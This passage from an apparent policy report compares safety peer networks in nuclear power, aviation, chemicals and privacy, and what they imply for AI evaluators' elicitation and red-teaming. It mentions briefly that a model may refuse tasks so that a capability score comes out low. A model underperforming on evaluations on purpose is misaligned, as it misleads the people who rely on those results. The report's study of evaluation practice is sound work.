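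INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains how the reviews work. INPO and the companies agree on performance objectives, which broadly describe excellent operation and often go beyond what the law requires. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant to see how well it meets them. The team includes reactor operators and other specialists on loan from other companies, along with some of the host company's own staff. They watch people work, including control-room crews in simulator exercises, and review areas ranging from maintenance to safety culture.

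The team then writes a report on the plant's strengths and weaknesses. The company has to say how it will fix the weaknesses, and the next team checks whether it did. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and tells the chief executive the rating in private. At the same meeting, the chief executive often hears subjective comments that are not in the report. INPO describes these as "often more intuitive" and hopes they will help the company deal with a problem before it affects the plant's performance. The comments let reviewers pass on a suspicion that they can't yet justify in writing.

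Chief executives must also attend a closed meeting where they see how the plants rank. Those with poorly performing plants have to explain to the others what went wrong and what they are doing about it, as Claims Journal reported in 2010. If a company still doesn't respond, INPO can go to the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never suspended a member, but a suspended company would have struggled to get insurance. The industry's collective insurer reads INPO's reports, and the ratings affect companies' premiums.

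The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, inspects them separately from INPO and can order them to close. INPO doesn't give the NRC its reports on individual plants, though it encourages companies to do so. If a review uncovers a defect that the law requires the company to report, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it.

### What reviewers take home

In 2006, companies lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. About a third of its technical staff were also on loan, usually for 18 to 24 months. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president testified in 2010 that some 13,000 people had taken part in reviews over the years. They advised their hosts and brought better techniques back to their own plants.

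A review could therefore pass on judgment in both directions, because the hosts hear what worries an experienced outsider and the outsider sees how another company does the job. The laser builders Collins studied learned from visits in much the same way.

Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, examined similar reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's international counterpart. The industry founded WANO in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. Its reviewers typically relied on tacit rather than explicit models of what makes a plant safe. They had formed these models partly from incidents at their own plants, and they looked for similar warning signs at the plant under review. When a reviewer reported something odd, the others would ask "so what?" and the team had to agree on why it mattered.

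That question makes reviewers explain ideas they may never have put into words, and their colleagues can learn from the argument that follows. AI evaluators from different companies could discuss a suspicious transcript in the same way. But reviewers may object to a practice only because their own plant does things differently. Wahlström and colleagues mention anecdotes about team members with very strong opinions of this kind.

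The hosts don't always learn much. Wahlström and colleagues report that reviewers tend to find the same problems again and again. They suggest that the findings may be too abstract to act on, that some may reflect dilemmas with no good solution, or that staff may be too busy with daily operations. WANO's staff told them they had no clear explanation. The three researchers relied on documents and conversations at WANO's Paris office, so they couldn't measure what reviewers changed when they got home. Most of the testimony that reviewers bring back better practices comes from people who run the programmes.

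After secret INPO reports leaked in 1993, the watchdog group Public Citizen compared them with the NRC's public reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, INPO had recorded a range of operating problems that the NRC apparently neither investigated nor made public. This suggests that the experienced colleagues on INPO's teams noticed problems that official inspectors missed or chose not to pursue.

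### Better results with several possible causes

American plants improved greatly after INPO's founding, as its own figures show.

| Measure for a typical plant | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 6 | 0 |
| Workers' total radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of this change, draws on more than 100 interviews and gives INPO much of the credit. The title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any plant would threaten all of them. That belief gives them a reason to share safety knowledge, as von Hippel's model predicts, and to help even companies that have nothing to offer in return.

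The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that this shared interest was not always enough. INPO's reviewers had criticised how the plant was run for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't act on their judgment until the NRC intervened. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

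Every American nuclear company belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies replaced faulty equipment. Leaking steam generators, for example, caused many of the lost operating hours in the early 1980s, and INPO acknowledges that new generators helped improve performance.

Electricity market reform is another possible cause. Before the late 1990s, regulators generally let companies charge prices that covered their costs, so a company lost little when a reactor stood idle. About half of the reactors then passed to owners who sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, cited in Hausman (2014), found that this change raised output at these plants by about 10 percentage points. A 10-point gain at half the plants would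 raise the industry's average by about 5 points. That is less than a fifth of the 28-point increase in the table, so most of the increase must have had other causes.

Critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* compared plants that changed hands with those that didn't, before and after the sales. The sold plants had fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, although the estimates were imprecise. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*.

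Both groups of plants belonged to INPO throughout, so this research can't show what INPO contributed. It does suggest that competition doesn't have to make safety worse, although Hausman thinks this depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. The companies continued to share safety information after some of them became competitors, but kept their costs and marketing data private. The company managers in Nanchang made a similar distinction with news of the grant.

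Market reform also shows why output is a doubtful measure of safety. An owner who has more to gain from running a reactor may maintain it better, but may also keep it running when it should be shut down.

### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, was still doing so. There was no accident, but GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, called it the country's most serious nuclear safety issue since Three Mile Island.

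INPO had given Davis-Besse its top rating, according to MIT professor Andrew Kadak in *Davis Besse Assignment* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2006). Kadak concluded that INPO did not have an effective evaluation programme. The NRC had done no better, rating the plant's maintenance and engineering as superior in 1997. One failure can't show how often INPO's reviewers are wrong, especially when their successes stay private, but this one is hard to excuse because signs of a leak had been visible for years.

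The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* examined why people had missed the signs. Outside reviewers, whom the task force did not name, had noted the plant's long history of leaks but hadn't put the signs together. The plant's own auditors praised its engineers for thoroughly cleaning acid deposits off the lid in 2000, but the engineers had left some deposits there, partly because the schedule required them to put the lid back. The auditors had checked the paperwork without looking at the lid or the video of it. They may well have believed this was a proper audit.

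Davis-Besse's staff had already had a chance to learn about this kind of corrosion in 1998, when boric acid dissolved all of one valve nut at the plant and 93% of another. They learned that white deposits were fairly harmless but red or brown ones meant the acid was dissolving steel. The plant added this to its training and tested people on it. Some people who took the training still didn't understand what the colour meant, and some who later tried to clean the lid had never taken it.

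In May 2001, an engineer from Davis-Besse explained the lesson to people from other companies at an industry workshop. The final slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" At the time, acid was eating through the lid of the engineer's own reactor. The NRC task force concluded that staff should have found the damage by the spring of 2000 if they had applied what they learned from the valve.

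Davis-Besse's staff had therefore written down the lesson, taught it and discussed it with other practitioners, but nobody applied it to the lid. Many of them believed the lid was so hot that the acid deposits would stay dry and do little harm. They also generally did not know that two other plants had suffered unexpectedly severe acid damage in 1987. Similarly, an AI tester could know that models sometimes refuse tasks but not suspect a refusal when a particular score is low.

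INPO responded by sending a report to all American plants and asking their managers and supervisors to discuss Davis-Besse as a case study. In 2005 it added principles of safety culture to its performance objectives. The case discussions probably had a better chance of improving judgment than the principles. It is easy to agree with the principle that "A questioning attitude is cultivated", but the story of the lid shows people what they might fail to question.

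### Fukushima and the assumptions that reviewers share

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its cooling systems failed and several reactors were destroyed. According to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* (2011), WANO insisted that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted that it had exposed gaps in the association's work, including in emergency preparedness, severe accident management and, to some extent, plant design.

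WANO's reviewers mainly compared how people ran a plant with good practice elsewhere. Good operation would not protect a plant from a wave that its designers hadn't allowed for. Reviewers who judge a plant by their industry's standards are also unlikely to question an assumption the whole industry shares. Visits between AI developers could have the same weakness. A visitor might notice that one team tries less hard than others to bring out a model's abilities, but not that every developer's method for doing so is too weak.

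The nuclear industry had relevant experience before Fukushima. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) lists a flood at the French plant of Blayais in 1999 and a tsunami at a plant in Madras, India, in 2004. Felgate, then WANO's managing director, asked his audience of nuclear trainees whether WANO had failed and why the industry hadn't learned from such events.

WANO's members unanimously agreed to strengthen it after the accident. Most of the changes made it more like INPO.

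| | Before Fukushima | Changes agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between reviews | Six years | Four years, with a follow-up visit after two |
| Subjects | Mainly preventing accidents | Also emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and some aspects of design |
| Company headquarters | No regular review | A review of every member within six years |
| Grading | None | An assessment or grade for each plant |

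*WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) republished a trade digest that also mentioned sanctions for members that did not comply. WANO planned to increase its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 by 2014 to do the extra work. Reviewing plant design proved harder. In 2018, Nuclear Plant Journal described WANO as using some design information in its reviews but not evaluating the design itself. Major accidents are too rare to show whether the changes have made plants safer.

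WANO still kept its reviews confidential. Its president proposed publishing them in 2012, but the next chairman, Jacques Regaldo, told the journalist Will Dalrymple in 2013 that people speak differently when they know their words will become public. Regaldo also saw signs that members were becoming more open. He said some reactors had once never reported incidents to WANO, but by 2013 all of them did.

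However, a network can't spread lessons from an incident that someone hides. In February 2012, less than a year after Fukushima, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all mains and backup power for 12 minutes during maintenance. According to Felgate, the station manager hid this from the regulator and the company's headquarters.

### Pooled incident data in aviation

Airlines exchange safety information on a much larger scale, but mostly without visiting each other. In the United States, pilots and other staff can report their own mistakes through programmes that usually protect them from punishment. Airlines combine these reports with flight recorder data, remove the names and send the result to a shared system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched in 2007. Analysts can then find patterns that no airline would see in its own records, such as crews from several airlines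 often approaching the same airport too fast.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a separate group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, studies the causes of accidents and agrees on fixes, such as new equipment, different procedures or extra training. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) recommends that AI companies learn from this approach, including the principle that airlines don't compete on safety.

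The FAA has reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the safety team, and without a comparison group nobody can separate their effects. Aviation is easier to study than nuclear power in one respect, because with millions of flights a year, analysts can often see whether a fix has made a particular kind of error less common without waiting for a crash.

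Most of what airlines receive from this system is codified. A pilot can follow a new landing procedure without knowing which incidents led to it or how the experts argued about them. Removing names encourages people to report, but it also prevents readers from asking the crew what they noticed first. The experts who decide which patterns matter probably improve each other's judgment, but they are a small part of the industry. The data haven't replaced conversation, since American airlines also hold closed meetings twice a year where their safety staff describe incidents to each other.

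AI developers could pool reports of broken tests, missed refusals and scoring bugs in the same way. This would help testers recognise faults that someone else had already found. But there are so few frontier developers that removing the names might not hide where a report came from. Failures in many AI evaluations are also less obvious than a dangerous landing, because evaluators may not know they have underestimated a model.

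### What AI consortia can borrow

INPO is a formal organization, although it is private and its reviewers are colleagues rather than officials. It has a rulebook, compulsory meetings, an insurer that reads its reports and a regulator that can close plants. It needed this authority early on. According to Wallace, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more power and demanding more accountability from members. The nuclear evidence is therefore a weak guide to what AI testers could achieve by messaging friends at other companies.

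Peer review in nuclear power also gives only limited support to a formal version for AI. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, gave a talk at Stanford on why other industries have found INPO's model hard to copy. He pointed out in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) that the nuclear companies had been through the same crisis and used essentially identical technology. They mostly served separate regions, so they competed little, and they had no trade secrets to protect. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and their elicitation methods may be valuable secrets. They may share some of the nuclear companies' fear of a rival's accident, but a developer could also hope to win that rival's customers.

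*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply this history to AI. It draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and turns them into five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. The consortia include the Frontier Model Forum and a group convened by the US government's AI Safety Institute. The paper's central argument is that voluntary programmes can reduce AI risks by using developers' own expertise and resources, without overburdening companies.

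The developers' expertise is a good reason to involve them. INPO's reviewers could apparently spot problems the regulator overlooked, and few people outside the frontier companies have tested many frontier models. But calling INPO "voluntary" is misleading, since a company that left would have trouble insuring its plants. An AI consortium that copied INPO's visits and meetings without the insurer or the regulator might get the same response INPO got from Peach Bottom.

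Simpson and colleagues also chose two industries where they believed consortia had been key to improving safety. Studying only successes can show what those consortia had in common, but not whether less successful ones shared it. The chemical industry, for example, set up a safety programme without sanctions, and the next section describes how its members behaved.

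## Studies of networks that spread the appearance of compliance

Ontario's hospitals reported using their surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations, but teams probably did not go through all of it. Since the 1970s, some sociologists have argued that organisations often adopt procedures without fully following them, and that professional networks help spread these procedures. On this view, contact between AI testers could make developers' safety work look more alike without making it better.

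### Why organisations adopt procedures they hardly use

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) set out the theory that certain departments, job titles and procedures come to be seen as marks of a well-run organisation. Adopting them makes outsiders see the organisation as legitimate, which brings it money, staff and protection from criticism, whether or not the procedures improve the work.

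Approved procedures often fit badly with daily work, so organisations tend to keep the two separate, a practice sociologists call decoupling. For example, a school may require every teacher to hold a certificate but rarely check what happens in the classroom. Everyone assumes in good faith that the teachers are doing their jobs.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike. Governments and powerful customers push them in the same direction, and managers who are unsure what to do copy organisations that seem successful. Professionals who had similar training and meet through the same associations also develop similar ideas about how an organisation should work, and take those ideas from one employer to the next.

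AI testers can rarely be sure that they have tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, so they have good reason to copy each other. But useful practices also spread through professions, so testers' methods becoming more similar does not by itself show that they are copying only for appearance.

### How grievance procedures became evidence of fairness

In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger (1999) traced internal grievance procedures, which let employees complain to the company, through this process. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. Personnel professionals recommended grievance procedures, and writers in their professional journals promised that these would help employers avoid or win lawsuits, although the courts had so far given little support to the idea.

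Many employers adopted the procedures, and judges gradually came to accept them as evidence of compliance. In two decisions in 1998, the US Supreme Court made them part of a defence against some sexual harassment claims. The profession's advice had become correct, partly because so many employers had followed it.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, examined the courts' role in this process in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the existence of such procedures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. They were especially likely to do so when a case depended on something they could not observe directly.

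This research shows how a profession can give vague law a definite meaning without first showing that its solution works. Some of the grievance procedures probably did help employees. A regulator judging an AI developer's testing would face a similar difficulty to the judges, because effort is hard to see from outside. The regulator would be tempted to ask only whether the developer had followed a recognised procedure.

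### Early and late adopters of quality management

Total quality management is a set of methods for reducing errors and improving how an organisation works. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, studied its spread using surveys and records from more than 2,700 American hospitals. They compared the mix of quality practices each hospital had introduced with the usual mix at other hospitals that had adopted the methods, and treated a closer match as a sign of more conformity and less customisation.

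Hospitals that adopted early tended to customise the methods and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to conform and gained legitimacy by doing so. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Customization or conformity?*, Westphal and colleagues studied two kinds of network tie, alliances between hospitals and membership of the same hospital group, and found that these ties had opposite effects at different times.

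| | Effect of having more partners that had adopted the methods |
|---|---|
| **Early adopters** | The hospital conformed less |
| **Late adopters** | The hospital conformed more |

A likely explanation is that early adopters had no standard programme to copy. They could ask how their partners had adapted the methods, then adapt them to their own problems. Later, partners could show them what a respectable programme looked like. The same kind of relationship may therefore have passed on judgment at first and a template later.

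Hospitals that conformed more to the standard programme were less efficient, which is hard to explain if late adopters conformed simply because everyone knew by then which practices were best. Late adopters may have had weaker managers, though, and the researchers could not randomise when a hospital adopted the methods. In *Top manager and network effects on the adoption of innovative management practices*, Young, Charns and Shortell (2001) found that both senior managers and networks influenced adoption within one public hospital system.

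*The Sequence of Isomorphism* (2021) reports a similar pattern in surveys of universities and hospitals. Early adopters of quality management were more likely to have practical reasons for it, while late adopters were more likely to be responding to others' expectations.

Conformity is useful when the same method works everywhere. The five practices that prevent central line infections work in any intensive care unit, so a hospital that customised them by leaving out hand-washing would be worse off. Customising is more useful when problems differ from place to place or nobody knows the best method yet, and both are true of AI evaluation. If AI evaluation follows the same course as quality management, testers will learn more from each other before their employers settle on a standard form of evaluation than after.

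### Responsible Care and its velvet glove

The chemical industry offers a better test of whether a network changes behaviour, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a network. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) uses these reports to study Responsible Care, a programme the industry's main American trade association launched in 1989.

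The association was trying to repair the chemical industry's reputation. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies' mistakes also hurt the careful ones.

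Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association also held thousands of meetings a year, where companies could discuss problems, learn better methods and put pressure on those that were falling behind. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so over the codes.

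King and Lenox collected data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. These companies may have joined to get help or the protection of a respectable label.

From 1990, members of Responsible Care reduced their emissions, relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. Non-members sped up their reductions after the programme began, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies outside it.

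The finding that members did worse is less secure than later summaries often imply. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, and they called it "weakly supported". That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it might have missed a real effect. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more thoroughly. Still, none of the tests found that members improved faster, despite their meetings.

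This is partly because the codes specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but chose their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

Later research has had mixed results. One study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, which tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, found that members' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

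Membership seems, by contrast, to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. This estimate relies on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators pushed companies to join but had no other effect on accidents. That is questionable, because the same pressure might have led companies to replace old equipment. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit was less than a quarter as large.

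If both results are right, companies' own interests may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, so members had more reason to use what they learned about accidents than what they learned about emissions. Similarly, an AI tester has good reason to use a rival's advice about a broken test environment, because the fault wastes time and computing power. Advice that might reveal a dangerous ability, and so delay a release, could be less welcome.

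Critics of Responsible Care often blamed the lack of outside checks. Andrew King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that more successful programmes often combine third-party compliance checks with outside pressure and a forum for revising the rules. From 2005 the association required independent certification, which let researchers test whether it helped.

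Two studies of third-party certification did not detect a benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. This may be because certification concerned companies' management systems, and an auditor can find a system in good order without learning whether it has reduced pollution. The auditors at Davis-Besse made a similar mistake when they checked the paperwork but did not inspect the reactor lid.

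The industry has tended to defend the programme by pointing to its procedures and reputation. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), industry spokesman Terry Yosie answered King and Lenox's findings by citing a modernised management system and praise for Responsible Care at a United Nations summit. The praise showed that the programme had gained legitimacy, but this was not in dispute.

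The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, also publishes results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but covers only members. In the period King and Lenox studied, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry. Members could truthfully have reported large reductions then too, although they were improving no faster than non-members.

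### Two accounts of privacy professionals

Privacy officers do work more like that of AI evaluators, because they often have to interpret vague rules inside a company that wants to move faster. Two books based on interviews reached nearly opposite conclusions about privacy officers.

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. American law had no general list of privacy duties for companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices. Officers had to work out what that meant for their own products, and did so partly by comparing notes with counterparts at other companies. Many came to see their job as meeting customers' reasonable expectations of privacy, which went well beyond publishing a notice and getting people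 to click "agree".

Bamberger and Mulligan found that in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, privacy work more often meant satisfying formal requirements. Their study is some of the best evidence that a professional network can develop judgment on questions the rules don't cover. But American privacy officers also had help from the regulator, because the threat of enforcement, and of having to tell customers about a data breach, made executives listen to them.

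Ari Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) describes technology companies that had privacy policies, training courses, assessment forms and specialist teams, but whose products kept collecting large amounts of data. Engineers often thought of privacy as data security or a form to fill in, if they thought of it at all. Many privacy staff sincerely believed they were protecting users. Waldman draws on Edelman's work and argues that the paperwork let companies look compliant without changing their designs.

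| | Bamberger and Mulligan | Waldman |
|---|---|---|
| Main interviewees | Senior privacy officers known as leaders in the field | Engineers and others who worked on products, as well as lawyers and privacy staff |
| What they could describe best | The company's strategy and their own influence on it | What reached the people designing a product |
| European law at the time | Before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Largely after the European Union had adopted the GDPR |

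The choice of interviewees could account for much of the disagreement. Respected privacy officers probably worked at better companies than average, and they had reason to think well of their own influence. A privacy officer might also have persuaded the board to adopt an ambitious policy that reached the engineers as a two-page form. If so, Bamberger and Mulligan's account and Waldman's could both be accurate descriptions of the same company.

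The profession was changing too. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, required companies to document much more of their work and exposed them to large fines. Companies that had never employed privacy staff now needed them, and vendors sold ready-made forms and software. Those companies resemble the hospitals that came late to quality management and copied the standard programme. Neither book tests this explanation or measures how well companies protected their users. A better study would choose companies at random and follow one privacy requirement from the officer who wrote it to the finished product.

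For AI, this is a reason not to rely on what heads of safety say about their networks. The people who run the tests are better placed to say whether anything has changed.

### Signs that a practice has changed the work

Outsiders can rarely measure the results of safety work directly, but they can look for signs that are harder to fake than a policy, such as local adaptation. A developer that took another company's elicitation checklist seriously would probably delete some items, add others and be able to explain why. The reasons matter because companies can also adapt a rule to make it easier to meet, as Responsible Care allowed with its waste targets. A reviewer could ask whether each change made the check more or less likely to find a problem.

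Changed decisions are stronger evidence that an assessment had an effect. A company might redesign a product because of a privacy assessment, or an AI developer might throw out a score, repeat a test or delay a release because of an evaluation. In one small example, Anthropic chose to finish a round of testing three days late so that it could improve its elicitation. A single case may be unusual or chosen for show, so it is better to count how many evaluations in a series ended differently from how the team had expected.

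Organisations that look hard for problems usually find some, so finding them can be a good sign. The English intensive care unit that Matching Michigan changed most began by discovering that its infection rate was shockingly high. If nobody in a network of AI developers ever admits to having underestimated a model, some mistakes are probably going unreported. Differences in reporting also make organisations hard to compare. If Responsible Care's members did report their emissions more thoroughly than other firms, their honesty made them look worse in King and Lenox's figures.

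Whether a network uses its sanctions is also informative. Responsible Care had expelled nobody for neglecting its codes. INPO had never suspended a member either, but according to King and Lenox, it had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. Members therefore knew that ignoring INPO could lead to a shutdown, so a count of expulsions alone can mislead. A group of friends at rival AI companies can do little more than stop talking to someone.

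Harsh sanctions can also discourage people from reporting bad news, and some English staff distrusted Matching Michigan because they feared this would happen. The leaders of the original Michigan project reduced this risk by applying pressure over missing data rather than high infection rates.

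## Interviews and tests that show what judgment AI evaluators use

A network can pass on tacit judgment about AI testing only if testers have some. Most of the evidence so far that they do comes from one government institute, which describes elicitation as partly a craft. Three research groups have interviewed testers elsewhere about how they work.

### Who the researchers interviewed

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people at 17 organisations in China about their daily red-teaming work. They used two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The interviewees included company staff, outside contractors and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

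For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. The researchers first read each person's published work so they could ask about particular choices. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students. The researchers also invited 16 people from industry, but only three accepted.

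The third group, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, interviewed 26 people for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, nearly all of them in the second half of 2023. The interviewees came from companies, universities, government and public red-teaming events. The researchers also watched three public events. The research institute Data & Society published the report with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

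Most of these testers were looking for offensive, biased or illegal answers. Few described measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so the interviews are a better guide to red-teaming than to the capability tests in developers' safety policies.

### Learning where to look

According to Singh and colleagues, technical testers need an "intuitive sense" of where a model is likely to fail. People who don't know how models are built or used struggle to know where to begin. One academic who had tested models for several companies said she learned more from each one, and now questioned things that would not have occurred to her before. An expert on AI governance complained that companies were recruiting testers with no grounding in the work, when testers needed at least some training in established red-teaming and war-gaming methods.

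One dataset maker told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he read samples of a model's answers to get "a feeling of how the model is actually behaving", then changed his algorithm accordingly.

Experience can also narrow what testers look for. Singh and colleagues found that testers who know a system well can become complacent and concentrate on familiar kinds of failure. An interviewee in China had seen company red-teamers become less inventive when they knew how their colleagues had trained a model, because they looked for faults that followed from the training. A visitor from another company might not have those habits, but could still share the whole industry's assumptions, as the nuclear reviewers did before Fukushima.

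Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had little opportunity to develop judgment. At a social media company, four colleagues each monitored a different set of banned keywords, and they discussed only those lists in their meetings. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. On another project, the entire red team was four part-time interns. If teams like these met their counterparts at other companies, they would probably share keyword lists rather than judgment.

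Testers also need to find out whether they were right. Contractors told Singh and colleagues that companies rarely explained how they had handled the problems the contractors found. One could not tell whether his team's feedback had changed anything. Confidentiality agreements made this worse. Contractors often chose not to report a safety problem to the company that had hired them, because doing so could prevent them from speaking about it publicly later.

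A tester's good judgment is also of limited use if the employer doesn't want the results. One of the testers in China said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant one. These two accounts can't show how common such pressure is, but a tester at either company could learn a great deal from a network without making the company's products safer.

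### Choosing what counts as harm

In the dataset study, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that ten of the 22 participants reused existing collections of prompts, and that people generally accepted the established definitions of harm that came with them and rarely challenged them. One exception was a researcher who removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with how their creators had labelled them. Another participant chose a dataset because earlier papers in his field had used it, so he could compare results fairly. This is good scientific practice, but it can also make one group's early choices the standard for everyone, much as late adopters of quality management copied the usual programme.

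People who built their own datasets had to make more of these choices themselves. A team collecting prompts about social stigmas asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country.

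The interviewees could explain most of these choices when asked, so in Collins's terms the knowledge was relational. Deciding where harm begins also draws on the standards of a community, which is closer to collective knowledge. But this community was narrow, as none of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with anyone outside computer science. One did point out that judging instructions for making poison gas would take a professional.

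Lists of known harms help testers avoid gaps, but they can discourage people from looking further. An industry tester told Singh and colleagues that people tend to report problems in the categories a list names, even when organisers invite them to look beyond it. Another preferred to give few instructions, hoping testers would find harms she had not considered.

Ren and colleagues call such lists "rarely sufficient in practice", partly because defenders often see them in advance and protect the model against exactly those problems. One manager therefore told testers to use their imagination and avoid any method already described online, because the engineers would have defended against it. One risk of this advice is that nobody checks whether those defenses work.

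### Knowledge that interviews miss

An interview records only what people can put into words and think worth mentioning. The Russian physicists in Collins's sapphire study might not have thought to tell an interviewer about greasing the thread. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that observation could uncover tacit parts of the work. They chose interviews partly because companies and universities keep much of their red-teaming confidential, and partly because watching people does not reveal their reasons. Singh and colleagues' public events were open to observers, but developers' internal tests are a different setting.

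The interviews also can't show whether anyone's judgment is good. None of the three studies compared what experienced testers and beginners found in the same model. The academic who felt she was improving may well have been right, but participants in hospital collaboratives believed in improvements that researchers could not confirm.

Calling a skill intuitive also doesn't show that it can't be written down, as Cowan, David and Foray would point out. Many of these testers were new to a young field, so much of what they knew may not have been written down yet.

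### What testers have written down

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what a developer should publish about benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

A developer following STREAM names the model version it tested and the safeguards that were active. It lists its elicitation methods, including the prompts, tools and any extra training. For full credit, it also gives example prompts where possible and its limits on computing time or answer length. The developer also reports how graders scored the answers, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about what the results meant.

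The standard includes sample text from an imaginary developer whose six researchers spent eight weeks on elicitation. They first tried their methods on a few questions, read the transcripts for spurious failures and revised the methods. Reporting these details is close to Collins's proposal that scientists publish how much time and how many attempts a result took, although the STREAM checklist has no item for failed attempts.

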